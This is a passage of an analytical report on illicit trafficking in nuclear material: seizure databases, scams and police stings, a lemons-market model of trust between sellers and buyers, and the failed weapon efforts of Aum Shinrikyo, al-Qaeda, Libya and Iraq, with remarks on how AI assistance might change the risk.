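A small number of seizures could mean that there is little trade or that police detect little of it. Reporting practices could also explain part of the low count. Forty-nine states reported to the ITDB in 2018 and 34 did in 2025, although the database had gained members in between. The fact sheets do not distinguish states that had no incidents from states that had incidents but did not report them.

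The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard governments look. DSTO recorded 860 cases in its first decade and 1,582 from 2001 to 2009, an increase Zaitseva attributes mainly to greater awareness, better detection and fuller reporting. Cases involving weapons-usable material became rarer even as governments searched harder, and weaker reporting alone does not easily explain that decline. Zaitseva also counted 29 thefts of low-enriched uranium, highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1991 to 1999, and eight in the following decade.

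A harder problem is that the offenders who get caught may not be typical. Nearly all known cases of selling for profit came to light through police or intelligence work, and most of the offenders attracted attention while looking for a buyer. The IAEA describes most trafficking as opportunistic, with improvised planning and little technical skill. That description may be accurate, but the record would look the same if it was mainly amateurs who got caught. Zaitseva and Steinhausler concluded that the data could not show whether the crime was rare or well hidden.

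Drug researchers can get around this problem by surveying users, and ivory researchers can count elephants. Nuclear material has no equivalent method because hardly anything is known about demand. Zaitseva found no hard evidence linking the material in any intercepted case to a state or terrorist group that meant to use it. An attempted sale shows only that the seller believed there was a buyer, and the buyer was often an undercover officer. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded.

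Accounts of organised trafficking are not entirely consistent either. BusinessLIVE reported in 2024 that there had been no organised case for almost a decade. According to Physics Today, the IAEA's 2026 fact sheet mentions a few incidents over the past decade that seemed "more organized" and "better resourced", some involving people with a record of trafficking. Both accounts could be true if those incidents happened early in the decade or if states reported them late.

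Several of the seizures may also have a common origin. Zaitseva's list has four from 1994 and 1995 in which the uranium had exactly the same enrichment, and another two, from 1999 and 2001, in which it differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Matching enrichment is only a hint, but if these parcels did come from shared sources, there were fewer separate thefts than the list suggests. More matches would also lower the ecological estimate, which is based on a single match. Worryingly, though, a small parcel may be a sample of a larger stock. The IAEA reports signs of a larger unsecured stock in some cases, and Zaitseva infers the same from the gram-sized seizures of the 2000s, since the known thefts had involved kilograms.

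### How much reassurance the record offers

The reassuring reading of the trafficking data rests mainly on a downward trend. Purvis said in IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Security* (2020) that incidents with the most serious kinds of nuclear material had fallen significantly over two decades. The highly enriched uranium that police seized in the 2000s appeared to be old, probably stolen before security improved, and some of the people holding such material had spent years failing to find a buyer. A terrorist group would not find it easy to buy material in such a market, if only because buyers and sellers have so much trouble finding each other.

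The same facts are also worrying. Material that turned up ten years after its theft was outside control all that time, and the rest may still be missing. The IAEA still says that unsecured nuclear and other radioactive material "continues to be available" and that people are prepared to traffic it. Hundreds of failed sales of natural uranium matter less than one successful sale of enough weapons-usable material for a bomb, and a database of seizures is least likely to include the successful sales.

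The databases are good evidence that the visible market is small, mostly amateurish and short of weapons-usable material. They are much weaker evidence about thefts carried out for a particular buyer, because so few of those cases would be recorded. For the same reason, they might not show whether AI had increased the risk. If advice from an AI system made traffickers more competent, police might catch fewer of them, and the yearly totals could fall even though the danger had grown.

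## Scams and sting operations: what police and court records show

The databases count failed sales but rarely explain why they failed. Police files, court judgments and journalists' investigations cover fewer cases in more detail, including who was selling, what the material turned out to be and who was supposed to buy it. Sellers usually had much less than they advertised. When investigators could identify a buyer, the buyer was often one of their own officers or informants.

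### What the sellers had

The best-known nuclear scam is the sale of "red mercury", a substance that does not exist. Swindlers have offered it at enormous prices since the last years of the Soviet Union, claiming that it is a secret ingredient of nuclear weapons. Nobody has ever produced evidence of such an ingredient, and the samples that police seized were mostly mercury, its common compounds or dyed powders. The story has persisted partly because a swindler can always dismiss a disappointing sample as a poor imitation.

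Other scams use material that really is radioactive. Zaitseva (2007), in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*, examined 40 seizures from 2001 to 2005 that seemed to involve organised criminals, and only two included highly enriched uranium. Sellers passed off the specks of plutonium in smoke detectors as weapons-grade, described yellowcake and reactor fuel as highly enriched uranium, and offered caesium by the kilogram. In December 2001 a gang near Moscow tried to sell more than a kilogram of "weapons-grade" uranium. According to Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, it was reactor fuel enriched to 2.4%. In April 2003 Ukrainian authorities arrested two groups in the Odessa region who were selling caesium and strontium sources as weapons-grade plutonium.

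Some of these sellers were lying, but others had no idea what they had. Zaitseva and Hand (2003), in *Nuclear Smuggling Chains*, reviewed 700 incidents and found that the middlemen who got caught were most often amateurs, many of whom thought that anything radioactive would sell as nuclear technology. Six unemployed men in Vilnius had almost a kilogram of caesium-133, the ordinary form of the metal, which is not radioactive at all. A butcher in St Petersburg made the opposite mistake. He reportedly had about 3 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and kept it in his refrigerator so that it would not spoil. (Potter and Sokova mention that some Russian analysts suspect officials of inventing or altering that case.)

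Zaitseva and Hand report that press stories, often with exaggerated prices, gave many thieves the idea of stealing nuclear material. One was the first person known to have stolen weapons-grade uranium, who hoped to earn enough for a new stove and refrigerator. He learned from the stories that the material was valuable, but they did not help him find a buyer.

A completed sale does not prove that anyone wanted to use the material. Ukrainian officials told the press that criminal groups bought radioactive material from one another, each hoping to resell it at a profit, until one group could not find a buyer and lost its money.

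### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car. Owners know whether their cars are lemons but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars find that too little and decide not to sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars are withdrawn from sale. In the extreme case, only lemons remain and nobody buys anything.

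The same reasoning applies to weapons-usable material. Let V be what a genuine parcel is worth to a buyer, c the lowest price its holder would accept, and q the share of offers that the buyer believes to be genuine. If a fake is worth nothing, a buyer who cares only about the average result will pay at most q × V, so a genuine sale can happen only if

q × V ≥ c.

Suppose a genuine parcel is worth $1 million to a buyer, and its holder will not risk prison for less than $300,000. The holder will sell only if buyers believe that at least 30% of offers are genuine. If they believe only 10% are, they will pay no more than $100,000, and the holder will keep the parcel. That leaves only fakes on the market, and a buyer who understands this will pay nothing.

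Unlike a used-car seller, a nuclear smuggler has to worry about being deceived too, because the customer may be a police officer. If the holder in the example demands $600,000 to cover that risk, buyers have to believe that 60% of offers are genuine. *Nuclear smugglers sought terrorist buyers*, a 2015 AP investigation, reports that an informant needed some 20 meetings to convince a suspicious caesium seller in Moldova that he represented the Islamic State.

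Drug dealers face both problems and still do a great deal of business. They sell to the same people repeatedly, so a dealer who cheats loses customers, and a customer who pays reliably gains a reputation. But a sale of weapons-usable material might happen only once in a criminal's life, so neither side has a track record or future trade to lose.

Akerlof's argument only partly fits this trade. He assumes that sellers know what they are selling, but many of these sellers did not. He also assumes that the owner of something good can keep it at no loss, whereas a thief has little use for stolen uranium and may settle for the price of a stove. Mistrust would then lower the price without stopping the sale. The argument also concerns trade between strangers, so a government or an armed group that deals with a supplier it already trusts can avoid the problem.

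This barrier depends on buyers' ignorance, so better-informed buyers would weaken it. A buyer who was rarely fooled could afford to pay a genuine seller properly, so an AI system that made buyers more knowledgeable might help a rare genuine deal go ahead. More often, though, a knowledgeable buyer would turn the seller down, because nearly everything on offer is useless for a nuclear explosive. Knowledge would not put more weapons-usable material on the market, and buyers still would not know whether the seller worked for the police. On balance, greater knowledge would probably end many hopeless deals and make a few dangerous ones somewhat more likely.

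### Five cases

In August 1994 German police seized 363 grams of plutonium that had arrived at Munich airport on a passenger flight from Moscow. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995* (Ewell, 1998) reports that the buyers were undercover German police. A court sentenced the three main brokers, Justiniano Torres, Julio Oroz and Javier Bengoechea, to between three years and four years ten months in prison. This one delivery accounts for nearly all the plutonium in Stanev and Fetter's list of seizures.

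Many Germans were outraged that a sting had brought plutonium onto a plane full of passengers. Parliament opened an inquiry and called officials of the foreign intelligence service, the BND, to explain what they had known. Zaitseva writes that Germany prohibited such operations in 1996 as a result. She thinks the German stings of those years served a local political agenda and provoked some of the smuggling, and perhaps some of the thefts. But she credits them with forcing Russia and other governments to deal with the poor security of Soviet nuclear material.

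**Georgia, 2006.** Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian, came to Tbilisi with a sample of uranium and said he could supply two or three kilograms. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Uranium Smuggling Case*, an undercover Georgian agent posed as the representative of a Muslim man from a "serious organization". Police arrested Khintsagov and three Georgian accomplices on 1 February 2006. The uranium was genuine. Press reports put its weight at about 100 grams, while the Georgian authorities told the IAEA that it was 79.5 grams, enriched to 89%. A Georgian court convicted Khintsagov and sent him to prison.

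*100 Grams (and Counting...)*, by the journalist Michael Bronner, is the fullest account. Matthew Bunn, whose estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism appeared earlier, wrote the preface and found a "Keystone Cops quality on both sides". The investigators arrived for the final stage of the operation without cash and nearly lost the suspect. Khintsagov seemed just as incompetent, but there were hints that he was more than a petty criminal. He cross-examined witnesses himself and reportedly knew a surprising amount about nuclear matters, and his passport showed trips to Syria, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody established what he was doing in those countries, or whether the other kilograms existed.

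**Moldova, 2010–2015.** Moldovan police, working with the FBI, ran four stings in five years. AP reconstructed them from case files, wiretaps and interviews.

| Arrests | What police seized | Who was posing as the buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Depleted uranium | A police informant | Three arrests |
| June 2011 | Highly enriched uranium, ten grams or less | An informant with a supposed Middle Eastern client | Five years in prison for the go-between and three for the ringleader's wife; the ringleader escaped |
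| December 2014 | 200 grams of unenriched uranium | An officer acting for a supposed Middle Eastern client | Six arrests; five suspects escaped |
| February 2015 | Caesium-135, too weak for a dirty bomb | An informant from the supposed Islamic State | Three arrests; the suspected supplier escaped |

The June 2011 case was more serious than the others. The go-between, Teodor Chetrus, talked of supplying ten kilograms of uranium. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom in Washington, reported that American scientists matched the seized uranium to samples seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. US intelligence officials concluded somebody had stolen a much larger stock in the 1990s and had been offering parts of it ever since. Nobody has found the rest. Constantin Malic, a Moldovan investigator who worked on all four stings, was furious that his superiors had made the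 arrests so early. He told AP that they had "lost a huge opportunity to make the world safer".

Chetrus may also have had a real customer. When police searched his house, they found contracts for helicopters and armoured vehicles in the name of a Sudanese doctor, and a copy of the doctor's passport. Skype messages suggested that the doctor was also interested in uranium. AP calls this the first known attempt to sell bomb-grade uranium to a real Middle Eastern buyer. Accounts differ on how close the buyer came to getting it. An AP story in the Taipei Times (2011) reported that police were looking for a North African man who had tried to buy the uranium in Moldova and then fled, but the later investigation found that Chetrus was still trying to get the doctor a Moldovan visa. The authorities never found out whom the doctor represented or why he wanted the uranium.

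The uranium seized in 2014 shows how unreliable the prices could be. VICE News' *How Worried Should We be About Moldova's Recent Uranium-Smuggling Bust?* repeated a valuation of $2.1 million. AP later reported that the undercover team had paid $15,000, and no genuine buyer had agreed even to that price.

**The Ebisawa case, 2019–2026.** Takeshi Ebisawa, whom US prosecutors describe as a leader in the yakuza, the Japanese criminal syndicates, spent three years negotiating drug and weapons deals with an undercover agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. He also offered uranium, and later plutonium, on behalf of an insurgent group in Myanmar that wanted missiles in exchange. The buyer, presented as an Iranian general in charge of a nuclear weapons programme, was another participant in the sting, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Conspiring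 to Traffic* (2026).

Ebisawa pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 20 years on 3 March 2026. Matthew Russell Lee, who reported from the hearing, writes that prosecutors had asked for 30 years and the defence for ten, and that the judge thought 30 too long for a man of 61 (Lee 2026, *After Japanese Yakuza Member Pled to Life in Jail for Nuclear Trafficking*). A co-defendant, Somphop Singhasiri, had received eight years in January. Ebisawa's sentence also covers heroin, methamphetamine, weapons and money laundering, so it does not show how seriously the judge took the nuclear part of the case.

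A US laboratory found "detectable quantities" of uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in Ebisawa's samples. Kelley, the former weapons specialist, told Trimmer that this wording could describe a significant amount of plutonium or just microscopic particles of fallout from old nuclear tests. He considers this the most important unanswered question in the case. By contrast, the methamphetamine that Ebisawa's associates supplied was about 98% pure, and the heroin was at least 86% pure. They were in the drug business, where a good sample leads to a large order, and Kelley suspects that the uranium was an afterthought.

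On 7 October 2026, Georgia's security service announced the arrest of a Georgian man who, it said, had planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000 (Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026)). Uranium-238 cannot be used on its own to make a nuclear explosive. The next day, DFWatch's *Uranium suspect charged* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged the man with illegally acquiring and keeping radioactive material and had said they would ask a court to hold him in custody. He faces up to ten years in prison. The authorities described the customer only as a foreign citizen, so this may have been another sting or a rare case of a real buyer, perhaps one who did not know what he was buying.

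### Missing buyers

Potter and Sokova's table of ten serious cases from 1992 to 1995 lists only three stings, although they write that the purchasers in most of these cases were undercover police or intelligence agents. In most of the others, the police acted on a tip or found the material some other way, sometimes while investigating an unrelated crime. The typical thief of those years therefore had no buyer, real or pretended. Zaitseva's 40 later cases look similar. Investigators never identified an end-user, meaning someone who wanted the material for its own sake, and in more than 80% of the cases they could not determine where it was going.

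Real buyers do turn up for less dangerous material. Zaitseva and Hand describe a Turkish operation in October 1993 in which police seized 2.5 kg of natural uranium and arrested three Iranian secret service agents, who were probably the customers. In Moscow in 2001, police seized about 200 grams of caesium-137 and a down payment of $250,000 from buyers whom they described as Middle Eastern. In February 2026, according to Reuters, Georgia detained two people who had tried to buy $3 million worth of uranium and another radioactive material. Any of these people might have meant to resell the material, but the cases show that demand exists. Weapons-usable material is the only kind for which real buyers are almost entirely missing.

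There may be few such buyers. Police may have created much of the supply they then seized, or frightened real buyers away. Or real buyers may have got what they wanted without anyone noticing.

### Did the police create the supply?

Russian officials complained after Munich that Western agents were so eager to set up stings that they were creating an artificial market. Some Western specialists partly agree. Kelley says that government stings have created a market in some cases, and Zaitseva says the same of Germany and Russia in the early and mid-1990s. A Georgian minister unintentionally supported the complaint when he described the operations that led to Khintsagov. "When we sent buyers," he said, the smuggling channels "began to expand", according to the Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* (2007). But the buyers may simply have uncovered more of the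 existing trade. Georgia sent them because it had already discovered extensive smuggling, and an agent with money to spend will naturally hear about more of it.

In US federal courts, entrapment is a defence only if officials induced the crime and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. Ebisawa had a weak case by that standard. The Justice Department says that he raised the subject of nuclear material himself in 2020, and by pleading guilty he gave up the chance to argue otherwise at a trial. Analysts, however, want to know whether the material would have moved without the police. Someone who is willing to sell plutonium, and guilty of trying, might never have acted if a supposed Iranian general had not offered missiles in exchange.

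Zaitseva distinguishes stings that solicit an offer from those that respond to one, and found that none of her 40 cases seemed to have been provoked by the security services. When the services used stings, they had usually heard that somebody was already looking for a buyer. She considers stings an effective way to recover stolen material and wants governments to support them better. Bunn also favours more stings, because in Georgia they succeeded where other defences had failed.

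Even a sting that responds to a genuine offer can expand it. In Moldova, Chetrus telephoned a police informant about uranium, and the informant then asked him whether he could also get plutonium. Chetrus promised a free sample once the buyer had proved to be serious, but no plutonium ever appeared. A count of plutonium offers would have to include this one, although the informant had suggested it.

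Stings probably created some of the traffic into Germany, but they cannot explain most of the weapons-usable material in the record. In at least half of Potter and Sokova's ten early cases, police recovered the material without posing as buyers. The thieves stole it because they were poor and had read that uranium was valuable.

Ewell found no confirmed case involving weapons-grade material anywhere between the start of 1995 and the end of 1997, and there are three possible explanations. The stings may have been creating the supply, which then fell when Germany banned them. Better security may have reduced theft, as US spending on nuclear security in the former Soviet Union grew from $11 million in 1994 to $137 million in 1998. Or smuggling may have continued with fewer people in a position to notice it. Some of Ewell's sources told her that intelligence agents had begun to turn away offers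 of nuclear material after the scandal.

### Little demand, frightened buyers or hidden sales

The simplest explanation for the lack of buyers is that hardly anyone wants what the sellers have. Kelley notes that traffickers demand exorbitant sums for virtually worthless material, and that anyone with that much money would know better than to buy it. This explanation fits yellowcake and reactor fuel, but not the parcels seized in Tbilisi in 2006 and Moldova in 2011, which were genuine. Yet even genuine uranium seems to have been hard to sell. If the US officials are right about the Moldovan gang, its members or their associates spent at least twelve years offering bomb-grade uranium and repeatedly ended up dealing with police. Some of the same officials, however, think the stock has passed through several hands, which would mean that someone did buy it.

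Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium and was swindled, and several governments have looked for nuclear material abroad. But such buyers are few, and amateurs who tried to sell uranium at street markets were unlikely to meet one.

Stings may also prevent real deals by making everyone suspicious. Zaitseva suggests that after 1995 some traffickers gave up for fear of being caught, while others concluded that a European black market had never existed. Court records give traffickers good reason for that fear, since customers for weapons-usable uranium have often turned out to be police. People who keep trying apparently do not know this or are not much deterred by the punishment. Chetrus served barely three years of his five-year sentence. Two men in the Moldovan uranium ring of 2014 had been to prison after the earlier investigations and had gone straight back to smuggling.

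Fear of a sting may deter buyers more than sellers, because a government or a terrorist organisation has more to lose than an unemployed man selling a jar of uranium. This is almost impossible to measure, because a group that considered buying plutonium, suspected a trap and did nothing would not appear in police records.

Hidden sales are equally hard to measure and much more worrying, since the amateurs whom police catch may not be typical. Zaitseva reports that many experts fear a buyer will place an order with an established criminal network, a scenario that is plausible and unlikely to be detected. In a similar case involving less dangerous material, the director of a Russian isotope factory illegally exported radioactive iridium to a British company for at least two years before customs officers noticed, according to Ewell. That scheme had a buyer, a capable insider and repeated deliveries,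 unlike the cases in which police arrested someone with a sample and no customer.

No nuclear attack by terrorists has occurred, which is some evidence that they have not secretly bought nuclear material. But Zaitseva points out that a group might have obtained the material and then failed to build a weapon. If that has happened even once, the group now lacks knowledge rather than material, and help from an AI system would be far more dangerous than the usual argument that scarce material limits the risk implies.

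Lack of demand is enough to explain the failed sales of low-grade material, which makes up most of the trade. Failed sales of the few genuine parcels are harder to explain. Mistrust and police work probably prevented some of them, since the sellers were persistent and at least a few people were looking to buy. There is no positive evidence of a completed sale of enough weapons-usable material for a bomb, but the evidence would look much the same if one or two had taken place.

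### What 21 cases can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut, the "rule of three", for judging how much comfort to take from something that has never happened. Suppose that a share p of all deals in weapons-usable material has a real buyer, and that the known cases are a random sample of those deals. The chance that n cases include no real buyer is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance at 5%:

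(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For a reasonably large number of cases n, none with a real buyer, the 95% upper bound on the share of deals with real buyers is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Stanev and Fetter's list has 21 seizures of weapons-usable material, none with a confirmed end-user, which gives an upper bound of 3/21, or about 14%. Even if one deal in eight had a real buyer, a run of 21 cases without one would not be very surprising.

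That figure assumes that every case is separate and that cases with an unknown buyer had no buyer. The next table relaxes these assumptions and uses the exact formula instead of the shortcut.

| How the cases are counted | Cases | Real buyers | Highest plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 21 | 0 | 13% |
| Seven parcels that appear to come from two stocks count as two cases | 16 | 0 | 17% |
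| The Sudanese doctor counts as a real buyer | 21 | 1 | 21% |
| Police could tell who the buyer was in only ten cases (an invented figure) | 10 | 0 | 26% |

Investigators knew so little about where most of the material in Zaitseva's 40 cases was going that far fewer than 40 of the cases are informative. The upper limit is therefore higher than the 7.5% (3/40) that 40 informative cases would give.

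The assumption that the cases are a random sample is the hardest to defend. A case in which police pose as the buyer cannot have a real buyer in that role, however many real buyers there are elsewhere. Deals arranged for a particular buyer are also the least likely to be discovered. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a third of all deals have a real buyer, and that police discover 2% of those deals but 40% of the rest. Only about one in 41 discovered cases would then have a real buyer, and the chance of finding none among 21 cases would be about 60%.

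## Groups and states that sought nuclear weapons

Police files rarely show who wanted the nuclear material that smugglers were offering. But some would-be buyers and builders left other evidence, which researchers have used to work out why they failed. An attempt may fail because the people involved lack material or knowledge, are badly organised, or are discovered and stopped. Most known attempts ran into several of these problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much difference better knowledge would have made.

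### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied that a nuclear war would bring about Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, examines Aum and al-Qaeda because no other terrorist groups had shown as much commitment to getting nuclear weapons. Aum was rich, had recruited more than 300 scientists and may have had 35,000 followers in Russia.

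The cult Aum Shinrikyo first tried to buy a nuclear weapon. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, took a delegation to Moscow in 1992 and met senior politicians. Another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia eight times in 1994. His notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million, but a US senator who took part in hearings on the cult said it was unclear whether Hayakawa had discussed this with anyone. Russia's nuclear energy minister refused to meet the cult's representatives, and other officials were apparently unwilling to provide a weapon, nuclear material or design information. RAND suggests that these officials may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service or feared the consequences of helping a foreign sect, or that Aum's contacts may not have been good enough.

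Aum also considered building its own weapon. In 1993 it bought a sheep farm in Australia, partly to look for uranium. It found little, and Australian authorities refused to let key members back into the country. The cult could not have enriched the ore even if it had found a rich deposit.

Aum's scientists were mostly trained in medicine and biology. None was clearly a nuclear physicist, and RAND considers many of them second-rate. Accounts differ on whether Aum recruited nuclear scientists in Russia. US congressional investigators thought it had recruited at least two, but the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) lists its efforts to hire such scientists among its failures.

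Asahara had also given himself a deadline by predicting that Armageddon would begin in 1995. The cult's chemical programme was much further along than its nuclear one, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Aum remained dangerous despite the difficulty of getting a nuclear weapon, because its leaders turned to a weapon that was easier to get. The authorities detected the threat too late to prevent the attack, since Japan's strong legal protections for religious organisations had left the cult largely free from interference until then.

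Aum kept collecting nuclear information afterwards. In 2000 Japanese police found that members had broken into computer networks and gathered confidential data about nuclear facilities in several countries. A spokesman said the group wanted to know how to respond to accidents, and RAND could not tell whether it was considering an attack. Aum found confidential information much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons or material.

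### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda had money, a motive and the protection of host governments, first in Sudan and then in Afghanistan. In Sudan, in the mid-1990s, it tried to buy material for a bomb and fell for scams involving radioactive waste and "red mercury", a supposed weapons ingredient that does not exist. In Afghanistan it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists and may have tried to buy finished weapons. Newspapers and magazines variously reported that it had acquired 48 Russian "suitcase" bombs, more than 20 warheads at a secret base, or eight to ten portable weapons. RAND found no firm evidence that any of these deals went through.

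After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, journalists and others in Kabul recovered al-Qaeda documents about nuclear weapons. David Albright, an American analyst of nuclear programmes, studied some of them, concluded that the designs were not credible and found no evidence that the group had gone beyond theory. One document referred to "Saturium", an element that does not exist. A US official said that al-Qaeda could not have built a bomb even if it had been given plans for a real one.

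RAND lists several possible reasons for al-Qaeda's failure without ranking them. The group may have lacked the right experts. Nuclear material may have been better guarded, and Russian officials less corrupt, than Western analysts assumed. Genuine sellers, if there were any, would have been hard to find among the swindlers and undercover police. Al-Qaeda may also have attempted too much at once, since it was pursuing chemical, biological and radiological weapons at the same time. A British official told RAND that the group had "too many projects running simultaneously". It also lost its safe bases in 2001, though RAND saw no sign that it had given up.

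Better information would have solved some of these problems. A chatbot could have told al-Qaeda that red mercury and Saturium do not exist, which would have saved it money. RAND warned that the group might become a more knowledgeable buyer over time. But al-Qaeda would still have needed a genuine seller, and it is not known to have found one. Both groups seem to have lacked the material and the skill to use it, so fixing only one of these shortages would probably have left them without a weapon.

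### Libya

Governments face a different problem because they can try to make their own weapons-usable material. Much of the knowledge they need is about building and running the plants that produce it, so knowledge can help them obtain material. Once the plants work, help with the remaining steps also becomes more useful.

Libya struggled to get that far. It had plenty of raw uranium but could not enrich it. It imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing an operating centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium.

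Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984. A Libyan official decided the scientific and industrial demands were too great, and Libya declined. Around 1990, Libya bought some information from Khan's secret supply network and felt it had overpaid. It went back to the network in 1995 and eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. When it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it had received large numbers of parts but no complete set, and had not produced any enriched uranium.

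In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA reported in 2004 that Libya told inspectors it had never assessed whether the information was credible or tried to use it. The agency found no sign of weapons work, and concluded in 2008 that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or make nuclear weapon components.

Libya is the clearest known case of a government that had weapon documents and could do nothing with them, but part of the evidence is Libya's own account. The IAEA describes that account as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has found nothing to contradict a statement but too little to confirm it. Libya had also not been fully frank. It at first dated its dealings with Khan from 1995, about a decade after they began, as Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

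Libya's main weakness was a shortage of capable people. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed scientists and former officials from Libya and Iraq, describes laboratories that stood empty when the programme was meant to be growing. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she writes that some staff stayed away because of the commute and others because they had taken second jobs to supplement their low pay. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the state, including the institutions that might have noticed these absences. Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar at the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, that the Libyan authorities at one point believed they were five years from a bomb.

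Libya's nuclear weapons programme was already failing after two decades when detection and diplomacy helped end it. Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, and Gaddafi wanted better relations with the United States and Britain.

Khan's documents may have spread further. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was stored electronically and therefore easy to copy. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* adds that investigators found blueprints for at least two types of weapon on computers belonging to Swiss businessmen linked to Khan, and that the network had other, unidentified customers. Copies of weapon designs therefore exist whether or not an AI developer allows its system to discuss them. Refusing may still be worthwhile, because an explanation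 might help someone who has a document but cannot understand it, as Libya apparently could not.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq came much closer. The IAEA (2003) told the UN Security Council that Iraq had made significant progress before April 1991 but had not produced nuclear weapons. The report of the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, cites inspectors' findings that Iraq had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material.

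Iraq did have some weapons-usable material that it had not made itself, the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. This fuel was under international inspection, but according to the inquiry's report, Iraq planned to divert it to a "crash programme" for a weapon. Inspectors later accounted for all of it and removed it. For a time, then, Iraq's immediate obstacles were the risk of taking fuel that inspectors were watching and the remaining technical work, more than a shortage of material.

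Historians differ on how far Iraq still was from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The invasion led to the war and the inspections that ended the programme. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, accepts that Iraq might have built a bomb in time, but argues that its slow enrichment method would never have supported a large arsenal. These views are compatible, since one bomb would have been enough to transform the region's politics.

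Iraq organised its programme better than Libya did, but still poorly. Scientists stuck with technologies they liked even when these did not work, and the programme's leaders hid major failures and delays from Saddam. He realised that they were not telling him everything but had no institution that could check their claims. AI might help a government like his by reviewing technical reports and spotting implausible claims of progress, if the people writing the reports gave it accurate data.

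Outsiders did not detect the programme's true state either. Dennis says foreign intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they expected it to start from the methods other states had already reached, when it was repeating work from the 1940s. Inspectors learned the details only after the war. According to an IAEA statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, by the time they left Iraq in December 1998 they had destroyed or removed everything that would have let it make useful amounts of weapons-usable material.

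### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about which countries would be next to build nuclear weapons, which they called the "Nth country problem". In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore in California, one of the two that designed American nuclear weapons, set up a secret experiment to find out how far a country could get with public information alone.

The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had access to secret information about weapons. They were asked to design a "credible" weapon with enough explosive force to be militarily significant, so that a small country with a few of them would have more influence in foreign affairs. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers. According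 to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtained the declassified records, they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's "raised eyebrows" revealed something.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took until the spring of 1967, though the total effort was only three person-years. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies before James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the report, told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

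Public knowledge was therefore enough, sixty years ago, for two or three able physicists to produce a design that professionals believed would work. But the experiment tested only the design, since nobody built the weapon and the laboratory's "test" was hypothetical. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked openly inside a weapons laboratory, with a good library and no fear of the police.

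Government censors have also removed most of the technical reasoning. Burr (2003) notes in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* that they withheld the specific conclusions about how practical the design was. Outsiders know that the experts called the design credible but cannot check their reasoning.

The experiment assumed a country that already had factories and could make its own material. The surviving cost estimate for a plant to produce that material is about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year in running costs, with a staff of several hundred. Three person-years of design work would be about 1% or less of that staff's annual work. An AI system that did the whole design instantly would have saved the country very little of its total effort, although the country might not have needed to find three excellent physicists.

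The saving could be proportionally larger for a terrorist group, because it has no factory to run and probably no excellent physicists. When asked decades later, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden thought that a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

### Could a group build a weapon if it had the material?

Wier and Bunn's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006) gives the best-known argument that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon. Bunn also calculated the 29% risk of nuclear terrorism over a decade. Wier and Bunn accept that a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest things a terrorist group could try, but conclude that a well-organised and sophisticated group could potentially do it. They see little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough material would fail.

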